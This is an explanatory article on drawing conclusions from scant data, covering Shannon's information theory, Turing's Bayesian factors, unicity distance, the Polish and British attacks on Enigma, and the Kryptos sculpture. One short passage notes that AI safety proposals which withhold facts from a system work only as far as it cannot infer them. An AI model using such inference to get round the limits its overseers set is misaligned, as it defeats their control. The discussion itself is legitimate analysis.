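# How codebreakers, intelligence analysts and AI systems draw conclusions from very little data

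## What does it mean to learn much from little data?

Inference from fragments means drawing a firm conclusion from evidence that looks too slight to support one. Codebreakers do this when they read an enemy's messages without the key, intelligence analysts when they work out what an enemy's factories produce, and scholars when they decipher a script that nobody living can read. Much of the mathematics behind it goes back to the 1940s work of Alan Turing in Britain and Claude Shannon in the United States, who both worked on ciphers during the Second World War.

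In early 1940 Turing and Peter Twinn, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England, began working on German naval messages from 28 November 1938, enciphered on the Enigma machine. They guessed a phrase, nicknamed "Forty Weepy", that some of the messages probably contained. After two weeks they could read that day's messages, and they then read those from four other days, according to *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, a web history by Codes and Ciphers.

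In early 1943, American analysts at the embassy in London began studying the serial numbers on captured German equipment. From about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, most of them taken from captured documents, they estimated that Germany made 169 tanks in June 1940. British and American intelligence agencies had jointly estimated 1,000. German records found after the war gave a figure of 122 (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*).

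In both cases, the analysts knew beforehand what kind of answer they wanted and how each possible answer would show up in the evidence. Turing and Twinn knew how the machine worked but not the key, the secret setting that turned the readable text (the plaintext) into the enciphered text (the ciphertext). The tank analysts knew that German makers numbered their products in series, but not how long the series was. They needed the fragment of evidence only to pick one answer from a list that other knowledge had supplied. We can calculate quite exactly how far a given piece of evidence narrows such a list.

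### Counting possibilities

Information is measured in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If exactly one of a million equally likely hypotheses is true, a truthful answer to a yes/no question that splits the list in half leaves 500,000. A second such answer leaves 250,000. After the twentieth, one hypothesis remains, because twenty halvings divide a number by 1,048,576.

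Shannon (1945), in the confidential memorandum *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, called the same unit "alternatives" and noted that a choice from 1,000 equal possibilities comes to about ten of them. Every further factor of a thousand adds only ten more, so thirty yes-or-no answers are enough for a billion hypotheses. Copeland, in *Enigma*, a history of the British and Polish attacks on the machine, counts more than a thousand million million ways to set up the three-wheel model, which is about fifty bits. This slow growth makes it tempting to think that a clever enough reasoner could learn almost anything from very little data, an idea that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky turned into a story about decoding an alien message.

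Possibilities are rarely equal, though, and Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, allows for that:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is the sum, over all possibilities, of each one's probability p times the number of halvings needed to single it out (−log₂ p). It measures the average number of bits needed to identify the right possibility. It is zero when the analyst is certain and largest when all the possibilities are equally likely. For the million equally likely hypotheses, it is about 20 bits. If knowledge held before the fragment arrived gives one hypothesis a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 999,999, entropy drops by about nine bits, to about 11. The analyst asks about the favourite first, and half the time no more questions are needed, while the other half of the time about twenty remain.

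Shannon proved that extra information never increases uncertainty on average, and the same example shows why "on average" is needed. If the answer about the favourite is no, the analyst has learned something true, but their uncertainty has risen from 11 bits to 20.

Shannon developed this measure for ciphers before applying it to telephone lines. According to the cryptographer Diffie (2015), the 1948 paper that founded information theory and the 1949 paper on secrecy both grew out of Shannon's memorandum.

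The twenty questions find the right hypothesis only if it is on the list. If it isn't, the answers still eliminate entry after entry, and quite possibly one wrong entry survives all twenty by luck, because the list is so long. Having one entry left therefore doesn't show that it is right. Asking more questions can expose the error. If a wrong entry matches each answer only as often as a coin toss would, ten more questions will eliminate it in all but about one case in a thousand. An analyst needs more data to know that an answer is right than to arrive at one.

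### Evidence that only leans

Fragments seldom answer yes or no. A phrase turns up more often than it should, or a serial number is lower than expected, and this shifts the balance without settling it. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, gives the rule for such evidence, which he called the factor principle and which most people call Bayes' rule:

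odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that the analyst gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Turing gives the example of working out whether a man died of heart failure. He assumes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with only a quarter of other men. (He adds that his facts are no doubt hopelessly inaccurate.) The prior odds of heart failure are therefore 1 to 4. The man died in bed, which has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, so the odds become 2 to 3. His bedroom was on the ground floor, which has a ratio of 10, and his father died of heart failure, which has a ratio of 2.4. The three ratios multiply to 64, so the final odds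 are 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

Since 64 is six doublings, the three facts provide six bits of evidence. Two of those bits offset the prior, and the other four give the final odds. Turing added up evidence the same way, using a smaller unit called the deciban, which is about a third of a bit. The evidence can be added only if the facts are independent of one another, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who didn't. If the man had slept on the ground floor because his father's illness worried him, Turing would have counted part of the evidence twice.

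Turing's second case is closer to codebreaking and shows how much can be inferred from six letters. Three messages of an unknown type arrive, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. Turing put the prior probability that the cipher has a rule placing VG there at about 1 in 5,000,000. He guessed 1 in 500 that a cipher would have any rule of this sort ("a complete guess"), 1 in 15 that the rule would concern those two places, and 1 in 676 that the pair would be VG. If there is no rule and the letters are random, the chance that all three messages show VG is 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The resulting odds are roughly 60 to 1 for the rule. In bits, the letters provide 28 bits of evidence and overcoming the prior takes 22, which leaves six in favor of the rule.

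Turing's prior was a guess, but new evidence this strong quickly makes up for an error in it. If his 1 in 500 was ten times too high, the odds fall to 6 to 1, and a fourth message with VG in place would raise them to about 4,000 to 1.

Strong evidence against chance doesn't show that a particular theory is right, because the right one may not have been considered. Turing called his own argument "to some extent fallacious", since it allows only two theories, a permanent rule or pure chance. VG might instead hold for only that one day, or the cipher might simply replace each letter with another, with VG standing for a common pair such as TH. A one-day rule predicts the three messages exactly as well as a permanent rule does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and a hundred more messages from the same day would leave it at 1. The 28 bits are evidence against chance, but they don't establish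 the particular theory Turing had in mind. He told his readers to remember that there may be "other theories not yet suggested".

### Two ways to fall short

An analyst can fail because the data do not contain the answer, or because they contain it but extracting it would take too much work. Shannon distinguished theoretical secrecy, which a cipher keeps against an opponent with unlimited time, from practical secrecy, which depends on the work needed to solve it. Turing had the same distinction in mind when he wrote that, unless the traffic is very small, one key has a probability "differing almost imperceptibly from 1", but that nobody could find it by calculating the probabilities directly.

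A short encrypted message shows the information limit. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for some other letter throughout the message. Shannon wrote that fifty letters of ciphertext usually have only one plaintext that makes sense, while fifteen letters have many of comparable probability. The length at which the solution becomes unique is called the unicity distance. With only fifteen letters, a faster machine would produce the same set of possible plaintexts sooner, without showing which one is correct.

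The German navy's fourth Enigma wheel illustrates the computation limit. The wheel had 26 positions, so it added 4.7 bits to what the codebreakers had to find out, about as much as one more correctly guessed letter of plaintext supplies. But it could also multiply the search by 26. According to Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, a typical run on the bombe, the electromechanical machine that searched for settings, took 17 hours with the fourth wheel in its neutral position, where operators left it for weather reports, and 442 hours if all 26 positions had to be tried. Because bits add while search time multiplies, a problem can require little data and still take too long to solve.

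Good codebreaking depends largely on avoiding that multiplication of possibilities. Turing's worked example is the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by an amount set by a repeating keyword. A ten-letter keyword has about 140 trillion possible values. But each keyword letter affects only its own column, made up of every tenth letter of the message, so the analyst can test 26 candidates for each column separately, 260 trials in all. In one column of nine letters, Turing tried the key letter B, which turned the column into C, Q, W, S, S, S, O, A and V. The three S's raised the odds that B was correct, but the Q, a letter that made up only 2 in 1,000 of his sample of English, cut them twentyfold on its own. Overall, the odds fell by a factor of seven. The method works because the analyst can score each part of the key separately. If a cipher mixes all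 the parts of its key together, the analyst can't do this, and the number of possibilities still multiplies.

Some proposals for keeping an AI system safe rely on withholding certain facts from it. How well they work depends on how much the system could infer from what it still sees. More computing power would only help it search faster, so it would need more data or background knowledge to make up for missing information.

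### What to record about each case

Retellings of these feats tend to include only the fragment and the answer. A fair comparison of the cases requires four things about each: the fragment, all the background knowledge the analysts had before they saw it, the labour or computing they used, and the check that showed the answer was right. Here is that record for the two feats at the start.

| | Naval Enigma, 28 November 1938 | German tank output, June 1940 |
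|---|---|---|
| Fragment | One day's messages and a guessed phrase | About 1,200 chassis numbers to begin with |
| Background knowledge | The wiring of the wheels, which the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had worked out; the navy's set phrases; the small number of plugboard cables (six) then in use | Dates and makers' names from tank log books; the numbering habits of German industry, partly learned from an earlier study of tyres |
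| Labour or computing | A fortnight's work by hand | A small group of analysts, sorting and comparing numbers |
| Check | The messages turned into German | Engine numbers during the war, German records after it |

Background knowledge is the hardest of the four to measure, and it is easy to underrate because the work of acquiring it is done before the feat. Without the wirings Rejewski had worked out, codebreakers could not have tested anything with the guessed phrase. The knowledge also depended on such guesses. Erskine writes of the later machines that "without cribs, the bombes were useless", a crib being plaintext that the codebreaker guesses is in the message.

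The two checks differ a good deal in strength. Copeland explains the codebreaker's check with an imaginary Enigma that has one wheel and 26 positions. The analyst guesses that the first and fourth letters of a message are both E, and a machine tries every position. If none fits, the guess was wrong. If one fits, a clerk sets a replica to that position, types in the ciphertext and sees whether German comes out. By rough arithmetic, a false guess would still fit some position about one time in twenty-five. But a wrong position would hardly ever turn the whole message into German, so the analyst learns almost at once whether the answer is right.

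The tank analysts could not tell whether an estimate was right just by looking at it, since a monthly output of 169 seems no more or less sensible than one of 122 or 1,000. During the war they could compare the chassis figures with separate estimates from engine numbers, which would reveal a mistake in one series but not one common to both. They could not check their estimates conclusively until Germany had lost and its production ministry's files were open.

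## How much ciphertext does it take to determine a key?

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon calculated how long a message has to be before only one key turns it into sensible text.

Shannon's smallest example was the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He opened a book, put a pencil down at random and landed inside the word "increases", so his message began CREAS. He then used tables of English letter combinations to calculate how probable each of the 26 possible readings was after each letter. Over the first four letters, the probability of the correct reading rose from 2.8 percent to 3.8, 11 and then 37 percent. After four letters, the most probable reading was still a wrong one, PERN (as in "pernicious"), at 63 percent. The fifth letter turned PERN into PERNF, which does not occur in English,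 and the correct reading rose to practically 100 percent.

### Counting the keys that survive

Nobody can list the readings of a larger cipher this way, so Shannon replaced the real cipher with an idealised one. In this "random cipher", decrypting with a wrong key gives a string picked at random from all strings of the same length. The cryptographer Martin Hellman gave a shorter version of the argument in *An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography* (1977).

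A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits of information. A letter of English carries much less because the letters around it make it partly predictable. A U after a Q adds almost no information. Hellman used a figure of 1.5 bits a letter for English. The difference, 3.2 bits a letter, is the redundancy of English.

Now take a message of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of that length, and at 1.5 bits a letter only about a billion of them (2³⁰) are English. A wrong key therefore produces English by luck about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ tries. That is very rare, but a simple substitution cipher has 26! keys, or 4 × 10²⁶, because its key is a complete reordering of the alphabet. About 20 million wrong keys would still give a readable message. In general:

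expected number of false keys ≈ 2^(H − N × D)

H is the entropy of the key in bits, N is the number of letters of ciphertext and D is the redundancy per letter. Each extra letter of an English message divides the number of false keys by about nine (2 to the power 3.2). The expected number falls to one when N × D equals H, which gives the unicity distance:

unicity distance = H / D

For simple substitution, the key entropy H is log₂(26!), or 88.4 bits. Dividing by the redundancy of English, 3.2 bits per letter, gives about 28 letters. The expected number of false keys falls steeply around that length, from 20 million at 20 letters to a trillionth at 40, by Hellman's formula.

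Practical experience agrees quite well. Hellman quotes the American cryptologist William Friedman, who wrote that codebreakers could readily solve practically every such message of 25 letters or more. Shannon reported that with 30 letters there is nearly always one solution, while with 20 it is usually easy to find several. Some of the agreement is luck, though. Shannon used a lower redundancy, about 2.3 bits a letter, which counts only patterns up to about eight letters long. With the full 88 bits of key, that would give a unicity distance of 38 letters. But a short message doesn't contain every letter of the alphabet, so the codebreaker needs to find only part of the key, and with that correction Shannon got 27. Hellman left out the correction and assumed more redundancy, and the two differences roughly cancel.

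When a message lacks some letters, many keys give the same reading. For example, two keys that differ only in how they encipher Z and Q give the same reading of a message that contains neither letter. Hellman counted false keys because they are easier to count than false messages, but he warned that the count can make a cipher look safer than it is.

Hellman also proved that the random cipher is close to the worst a designer can do. If all keys are equally likely, no cipher can leave fewer false keys on average than the formula gives, minus one. Some ciphers leave many more, because redundancy helps a codebreaker only when decrypting with a wrong key produces text that lacks it. Hellman imagined a highly redundant language in which every letter comes three times in a row, as in FFFXXXLLL, but which is otherwise random. A substitution cipher turns each sentence of this language into another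 valid sentence, such as SSSBBBMMM, so a codebreaker could collect messages forever without learning which key the sender used. If the sender shuffled the order of the letters instead, the triplets would break up, and the codebreaker could look for the shuffle that restores them.

### A line of Enigma

The same division works for the three-wheel Enigma with ten plugboard leads. The operator chose three of five wheels and put them in some order (60 ways, or 5.9 bits). Each wheel had 26 starting positions, which makes 17,576 combinations, or 14.1 bits. The ten leads could pair twenty letters in about 150 million million ways, or 47.1 bits. The total is 67 bits, above Copeland's lower limit of fifty. Dividing by 3.2 gives about 21 letters, so one line of Enigma traffic should determine the setting. Simple substitution needs more text because the alphabet has more reorderings than this Enigma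 has settings.

The figure depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes that the codebreaker knows the wiring of all five wheels and the number of leads, and that every setting is equally likely. If operators had favourites, the entropy was lower and the distance shorter. It also assumes that military German is as predictable as English prose. If abbreviations and map references cut the redundancy to 2 bits a letter, the distance would be 34 letters. The figure leaves out the adjustable ring on each wheel, which controlled when the next wheel turned. The rings add about nine bits, or three letters.

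### A key as long as the message

In a one-time pad, which Shannon called the Vernam system, the key is a string of random letters as long as the message, and the sender shifts each letter of the message by the matching letter of the key. Each new letter of ciphertext still removes 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the key, but it also adds 4.7 bits by bringing in a new key letter. The codebreaker's uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 bits with every letter, so the number of possible keys grows with the length of the message and there is no unicity distance.

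The ciphertext XQMBZP decrypts to ATTACK with the key XXTBXF and to RETIRE with the key GMTTIL. Every other six-letter text also has a key that produces it, and since the sender drew the key at random, the ciphertext gives no evidence for one reading over another. Shannon called this perfect secrecy, meaning that intercepting the message does not change the probability the enemy gives to any possible plaintext. He proved that it requires at least as many keys as possible messages. If the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", one random bit is enough. For ordinary correspondence, the sender has to deliver as much secret key as text and must never use any of it twice. Reused key let British codebreakers break Germany's Tunny cipher machine.

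The key also has to be random. Some senders used a passage from a book instead, which added only about 1.5 bits of uncertainty per letter, while the redundancy of the message removed 3.2. As these figures suggest, codebreakers can usually solve such messages, and Shannon took their success as evidence that English is at least half redundant. He suggested adding several passages together to make the key. By the same figures, three would be about enough.

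### Texts too short to settle

Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge claimed solutions. He had in mind the ciphers that some readers found in Shakespeare's plays and took as proof that Francis Bacon wrote them. In such cases, a clever analyst may have "read a solution into" the text. Shannon wrote that a solution is trustworthy if the solved text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, but "highly suspicious" if it is about the same length or shorter.

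In April 1970 the unidentified murderer known as the Zodiac sent a San Francisco newspaper a letter with the words "My name is" and 13 symbols, eight of them different. If each of the eight can stand for any letter, there are 26⁸ keys, about 209 billion, or 37.6 bits. At Shannon's estimate of 2.3 bits of redundancy a letter, 13 letters remove about 30 bits, so well over a hundred readings should survive as passable English. The true number is probably larger, because names don't closely follow the statistics of English prose. Even at Hellman's 3.2 bits, the text is barely longer than its unicity distance. A suspect's name that fits is a reason to investigate the suspect, but it takes other evidence to show that the reading is right.

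The Dorabella cipher, a note of 87 symbols that the composer Edward Elgar sent to a young friend, Dora Penny, in 1897, is three times as long as the unicity distance for simple substitution. If Elgar had merely swapped letters for symbols in ordinary English, only one reading would make sense, and somebody would presumably have found it by now. He may have used private words, odd spellings or meaningless symbols, or there may be no message. A solver can allow for any of these, but each allowance makes it easier for a wrong reading to fit. For example, letting the solver treat any symbol as meaningless adds as much as one bit of choice per symbol, which roughly doubles the size of the key and leaves fewer letters to test it against. With a few such allowances, many readings fit the 87 symbols.

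### Determined but out of reach

The unicity distance doesn't depend on how much work it takes to find the key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, enciphers text in blocks of 16 characters, and its smallest version has a 128-bit key. Computers commonly store each character of English in eight bits, of which about 1.5 carry information, so the redundancy is about 6.5 bits a character. Dividing 128 by 6.5 gives a unicity distance of about 20 characters, which is shorter than a newspaper puzzle's, so two blocks determine the key. The largest version has a 256-bit key, which takes three blocks.

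Yet nobody has published a practical way of finding the key. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would take about five trillion years on average to find it. AI systems have begun to contribute to this field, but the attack the AI company Anthropic announced in July 2026 was on a simplified version of AES, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*.

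Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to try every key of even a simple substitution cipher. Codebreakers solve these ciphers by hand because they can rule out keys in large groups. In a message of 200 letters, they can safely sort the letters by frequency into groups of two, nine, nine and six. Shannon calculated that this removes about 40 of the 88 bits of uncertainty about the key, whereas ruling out a single key removes about 10⁻²⁵ of a bit.

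Codebreakers can also save work by collecting more text. Shannon described how solving a cipher takes a lot of work when there is only just enough ciphertext to determine the key. The work drops quickly as more text arrives, until it reaches a minimum that extra text can't lower. To keep that minimum high, he advised designers to spread the patterns of the language over long stretches of ciphertext ("diffusion") and make the relation between those patterns and the key as complex as possible ("confusion"). AES does both repeatedly, so a codebreaker with a great deal of ciphertext is hardly better off than one with two blocks.

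### When the method is unknown

Shannon's calculation also assumes that the codebreaker knows which type of cipher the sender used. He defended this on the grounds that an enemy will find out sooner or later, and that the type of cipher can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker is considering a thousand types, choosing among them takes ten more bits of information, or about three more letters of English. Mistakes about how likely each type is also matter little, because the number of false keys falls so fast as the message gets longer. Shannon thought that a message between Martian invaders might be an exception, because the codebreaker's starting probabilities would mean almost nothing. These arguments hold only if the right type is among the thousand.

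This may be what went wrong with Kryptos, a copper sculpture with four enciphered passages that the artist Jim Sanborn installed at the headquarters of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1990. Scientific American's *How the World's Most Famous Code Was Cracked* explains how he enciphered the first three. For the first two, of 63 and 372 characters, he used the Vigenère cipher with the keywords PALIMPSEST and ABSCISSA and a rearranged alphabet that he also engraved on the sculpture. By Shannon's estimate, it takes about two letters of ciphertext to determine each letter of a random Vigenère key, or 20 for a ten-letter key. PALIMPSEST is easier to determine because it is a dictionary word. In the third passage, of 337 characters, the letters had the same frequencies as in ordinary English. From these frequencies, codebreakers concluded that Sanborn had moved the letters around without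 replacing them.

A team at the National Security Agency solved all three in 1992 but did not announce it. David Stein, a CIA analyst, solved them by hand in 1998, and the computer scientist Jim Gillogly solved them with a computer in 1999.

The fourth passage, K4, has 97 letters, and for 35 years nobody could read it. Sanborn eventually published parts of the plaintext, "EAST NORTHEAST" and "BERLIN CLOCK", a total of 24 letters. At 3.2 bits a letter, the 97 letters supply about 310 bits, and the 24 known letters raise the total to nearly 350. That is far more than a keyword cipher needs, but a cipher that rotates through four independently scrambled alphabets has 354 bits of key, and a one-time pad can't be solved with any amount of text. Solvers couldn't tell whether K4 was long enough because they didn't know the method, and therefore didn't know the size of the key.

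Two writers eventually found the text without deciphering anything. According to Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA's Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years*, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne noticed that the catalogue for a sale of Sanborn's solution mentioned "coding charts" at the Smithsonian Institution. Byrne photographed the papers, and Kobek realised that some taped-together scraps contained the plaintext. They emailed it to Sanborn on 3 September 2025. He confirmed it was correct and said he had put the scraps in the archive by mistake while being treated for cancer.

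The two men know the plaintext but not how it was encrypted, and they have kept the plaintext to themselves. Elonka Dunin, who helps run a large group of Kryptos enthusiasts, said that people who claim a solution but can't show how they got it "just get booed out of the room". The rule is sensible because anyone can write 97 letters of English that contain the published clues, and the method connects a proposed solution to the ciphertext.

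Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm in California, took custody of K4's solution in November 2025. Paradigm's *About Kryptos* still describes K4 as unsolved after thousands of attempts. The firm chose not to look at the answer and kept only a hash, a short string that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't practically turn back into that text. Anyone can pay a dollar to test a guess against the hash, according to Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione a uno* (2026). A guess with one wrong letter fails just as gibberish does, so solvers can't use the test to work out the answer a few letters at a time.

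## How was Enigma read from guessed words and operators' habits?

When an operator pressed a key on an Enigma machine, current ran through a plugboard and three rotating wheels to a fixed reflector. The reflector sent it back by another route through the wheels and plugboard to one of 26 lamps, which showed the ciphertext letter. The right-hand wheel moved one place with each key press and the others moved less often, so pressing the same key repeatedly lit different lamps. Every operator in a network set up the machine from the same printed daily key, which listed the wheels to use and their order, the setting of the adjustable ring on each wheel, and the pairs of letters to join with leads on the plugboard.

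Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, calculated that the Allies usually faced about 10²³ possible settings during the war, when operators chose from five wheels and used ten plugboard leads. Without the plugboard, there would have been only about 700 million. The best attacks therefore relied on features of the messages that the plugboard could not disguise.

### Chains of letters

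Rejewski, in Warsaw, made the first such discovery in the autumn of 1932. He had several dozen intercepted military messages a day and a commercial Enigma, which had no plugboard and was wired differently from the military machine.

At that time the daily key also gave one basic position of the wheels for the whole network. For each message, the operator chose three letters as its starting position. He set the wheels to the basic position, typed his three letters twice in case of bad radio reception, and put the resulting six letters at the start of the message. Then he turned the wheels to his three letters and typed the text. The first and fourth letters of every message were therefore encipherments of the same letter at two positions three steps apart, and those two positions were the same for everyone all day.

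Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives three such openings: dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Their first and fourth letters link d to v, v to p, and p to f, forming the chain d-v-p-f. With about 80 messages from one day, he could follow every chain until it came back to its first letter. On his example day, the first and fourth letters formed chains of 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters, and the third and sixth formed two chains of 13.

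The plugboard changes the letters in these chains but never their lengths. Call the swaps that the wheels and reflector make at the two positions A′ and D′, and the plugboard's swaps S. The current passes through the plugboard on the way in and on the way out, so the whole machine performs S A′ S⁻¹ at the first position and S D′ S⁻¹ at the fourth. Going from a first letter to a fourth letter combines the two:

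(S A′ S⁻¹)(S D′ S⁻¹) = S A′D′ S⁻¹

The two plugboard terms in the middle cancel, and the remaining pair only renames letters. A lead between d and k, for example, swaps d and k in the chains. The six leads the military used in 1932 could connect the letters in about 100 billion ways, all of which give the same chain lengths. The lengths depend only on the order and positions of the three wheels, which allow 6 × 17,576, or 105,456, possibilities.

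To go further, Rejewski needed to know which letters the operators had typed. He proved that two letters that change places at the first position always lie in different chains of equal length. This still left thousands or tens of thousands of possible solutions, so he guessed that some lazy operators had chosen three identical letters. *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* gives an example. The letters a and s each formed a chain of one, so they must have changed places, and an operator who typed aaa would have sent s as his first letter. Three openings began with s: sug smf, sjm spo and syx scw. In the second position, a belonged to a chain of three letters, while u and j belonged to chains of nine, which ruled out sug smf and sjm spo. If syx scw stood for aaa, a great many other openings turned into bbb, ccc and so on, so the guess was right. Rejewski could now read the starting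 positions of the day's messages without knowing how any wheel was wired.

When the Germans forbade triple letters, the operators began to avoid even double ones, and Rejewski's team used that habit too.

### The wiring of the wheels

Rejewski now knew how the machine swapped letters at six successive positions, and he wrote an equation for each. The unknowns were the plugboard, the right-hand wheel, and the rest of the machine, which he treated as one fixed part. This assumption held on most days because the other two wheels rarely moved during the first six letters. He did not know whether anyone could solve the equations as they stood.

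On 9 December 1932, according to Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, Rejewski's superiors gave him four documents that the French intelligence officer Gustave Bertrand had obtained from a German informant. They included the daily keys for September and October, with the plugboard connections, which removed one of the three unknowns. Rejewski then combined neighbouring equations to eliminate the fixed part. This left only the right-hand wheel, which had moved one place between each equation and the next. One pair of combined equations had several dozen possible solutions, and so did the next pair, but only one solution satisfied both.

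At first the method produced nothing, because Rejewski was wrong about the entry wheel, the ring of contacts between the plugboard and the first moving wheel. On the commercial machine these contacts followed the order of the keyboard, starting QWERTZU, and he had assumed that the military machine was the same. His superiors were thinking of stopping the work again when he tried alphabetical order, and the method gave him the wiring at the first test. Dillwyn Knox, the leading British codebreaker on Enigma, had been stuck on the same problem. When he met the Poles in July 1939, his first question was about the entry wheel, and his niece later wrote that he was furious at how simple the answer was.

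The Germans changed the order of the wheels every quarter, and September and October fell in different quarters, so each month had a different wheel on the right. Rejewski recovered both, and the remaining wheel and the reflector gave him little trouble. He was also lucky that the German instructions contained a sample text with its true encipherment, so he could check the finer details. Later editions used an invented example.

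Rejewski called the French material "the decisive factor". He knew of another way to work out the wiring. It required two days with the same or a similar wheel setting, and such a pair could be expected within several hundred days. But the work would have taken a long time, and he doubted that the head of the Cipher Bureau would have paid for it without certainty of success.

Once Rejewski's team knew the wiring, they could build replicas and needed only each day's key. They built a device that measured the chain lengths for all 105,456 wheel settings, and spent more than a year writing the results on cards. After that, finding a day's wheel order and plugboard usually took 10 to 20 minutes. To find the ring settings, they relied on most messages beginning with ANX, from the German *an* ("to") and an X for the space. In a two-week count early in 1938, they were reading about 75 percent of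 the Enigma messages that Polish stations intercepted.

In September 1938 the Germans dropped the shared basic position and let each operator choose one for every message, sending it unenciphered. The Poles could no longer assemble the chains, but a letter that appeared in both the first and fourth places still showed a chain of one at that position. Henryk Zygalski, one of Rejewski's two colleagues, punched a hole in a sheet of paper for every position where this could happen. If there were enough messages, stacking the sheets for a day's messages left a single hole showing. In December the Germans added two wheels, which raised the number of wheel orders from six to 60. The Poles could work out the new wiring because the Nazi party's security service had adopted the new wheels on its network but kept the old procedure. However, they could not produce the 58 further sets of sheets. They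 gave everything to the British and French in July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland.

In May 1940 the Germans stopped typing the three letters twice. All the Polish methods had relied on that repetition, so they stopped working at once.

### Sliding a guess along the message

Turing had been working on an attack that did not need the repeated letters. According to *Enigma and the Bombe*, a web history, he had found patterns like Rejewski's in guessed German words and the ciphertext that stood for them. In Turing (1999), in *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, a handbook that he wrote for his colleagues during the war, the worked example is a 25-letter crib, KEINE ZUSAETZE ZUM VORBERIQT ("no additions to preliminary report", with Q for the German CH). He enciphered it on a simplified machine, which makes no difference to the reasoning. The top row below gives the position of the first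 letter in each group of five:

```
position    1     6     11    16    21
ciphertext  DAEDA QOZSI QMMKB ILGMP WHAIV
crib        KEINE ZUSAE TZEZU MVORB ERIQT
```

A codebreaker who guesses that a phrase is in a message must also find where it is. The reflector helps because it joins its contacts in pairs. Current that enters it on one wire leaves on another, so the machine never enciphers a letter as itself. If a letter of the crib stands under the same letter of ciphertext, the crib is in the wrong place. Moving this crib one place to the right puts its first E under the E of the ciphertext, which rules that position out. Moving it two places to the right puts a Z under a Z, and moving it three places puts an M under an M, so those positions are ruled out too. One place to the left, none of the 24 overlapping letters clash, so this test can't show that the alignment is wrong.

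A letter of random ciphertext has a 25 in 26 chance of differing from the crib letter it is lined up with. A 23-letter crib therefore passes the test at a wrong position with probability (25/26)²³, or about 41 percent. Passing gives only about 1.3 bits of evidence that the position is right, so the test saves work but leaves many wrong positions. To learn more from the crib, a codebreaker has to look at how its letters are connected.

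### Loops and contradictions

In Turing's example, E becomes A at position 2, A is paired with I at position 23, and I is paired with E at position 3, so the three pairs form a loop. Turing called a diagram of such connections a picture, and his colleagues called it a menu.

Suppose that the plugboard joins E to some unknown letter, its partner. At position 2, the wheels must turn E's partner into A's partner, which the plugboard then turns into A. At position 23, the wheels turn A's partner into I's partner, and at position 3 they turn I's partner back into E's partner. So, if the wheels are in the right place, at least one letter must return to itself after the three steps. Which letter it is depends on the plugboard, but the analyst can run the test on the wheels alone.

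One loop is nearly useless, because at a wrong wheel position, on average about one of the 26 letters returns to itself by chance. This crib has five independent loops. The chance that some letter passes all five at a wrong position is roughly 26 divided by 26⁵, or 1 in 457,000. There are about a million combinations of wheel order and position, so a complete search should produce about two false answers, few enough to check by hand.

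Turing designed the bombe for this search. It contained many copies of the Enigma's wheels, which stepped together through the 17,576 positions of a wheel order. He needed 18 copies for the five loops. He also had to allow for the middle wheel, which moved once every 26 letters and would probably move within the crib. He assumed in turn that the move fell in each of five stretches, and left out four letters each time.

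A simple version of the machine would have tested one possible partner of E at a time, taking 26 times as long. Turing asked electrical engineers for a device that could test all 26 at once. Before they finished it, he or his colleagues found a mathematical solution, which was to follow the wrong guesses instead of discarding them.

In his example, the wheels are in the correct position. Suppose that E's partner is X. At position 2, the wheels turn X into N, so A's partner is N. E and A also meet at position 5, where the wheels turn N into W, so E's partner is W. This is a contradiction, because a letter has only one partner, but the analyst can keep going. If E's partner is W, the same two steps give O, and the analyst can continue from O and through the other loops. Eventually this single false guess leads to all 25 wrong partners for E, but never to L, the right one.

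The bombe carried out this reasoning with electrical circuits. Each possible partner of each letter had its own wire, and the wheels connected two wires whenever one pairing implied the other. Current fed into one of the wires for E spread to the wires for every pairing that followed from it. At a wrong wheel position, the current usually reached all 26 wires for E, which meant that E had no possible partner, and the machine moved to the next position. If any of the 26 wires had no current, the machine stopped and an operator noted the position for testing.

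Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician at Bletchley Park, improved the bombe with a fact about the plugboard that Turing's loops did not use. German leads had double plugs, so a lead that turned A into I also turned I into A. Copeland calls this "a fatal simplification". Suppose, in the same example, that E's partner is W. Then at position 2 the wheels make I the partner of A, and at position 23 they make D the partner of I. But if I is the partner of A, then A is the partner of I, so I has two partners, A and D, and the guess is wrong. Welchman's diagonal board was a panel of wires that connected "A's partner is I" to "I's partner is A", and did the same for every other pair of letters.

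The diagonal board produced contradictions without having to return to the starting letter, so the bombe could work from a crib with fewer loops. It also used parts of the crib that the loops left out. In Turing's example, the letters P, B, U and O are linked only to one another, and the board connected them to the rest. A wrong position could now lead to a contradiction in many more ways, so the bombe made fewer false stops and could use a wider range of cribs.

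If the guessed phrase was not in the message, or a radio operator had garbled one of its letters, the bombe could run through all 60 wheel orders without stopping at the right setting.

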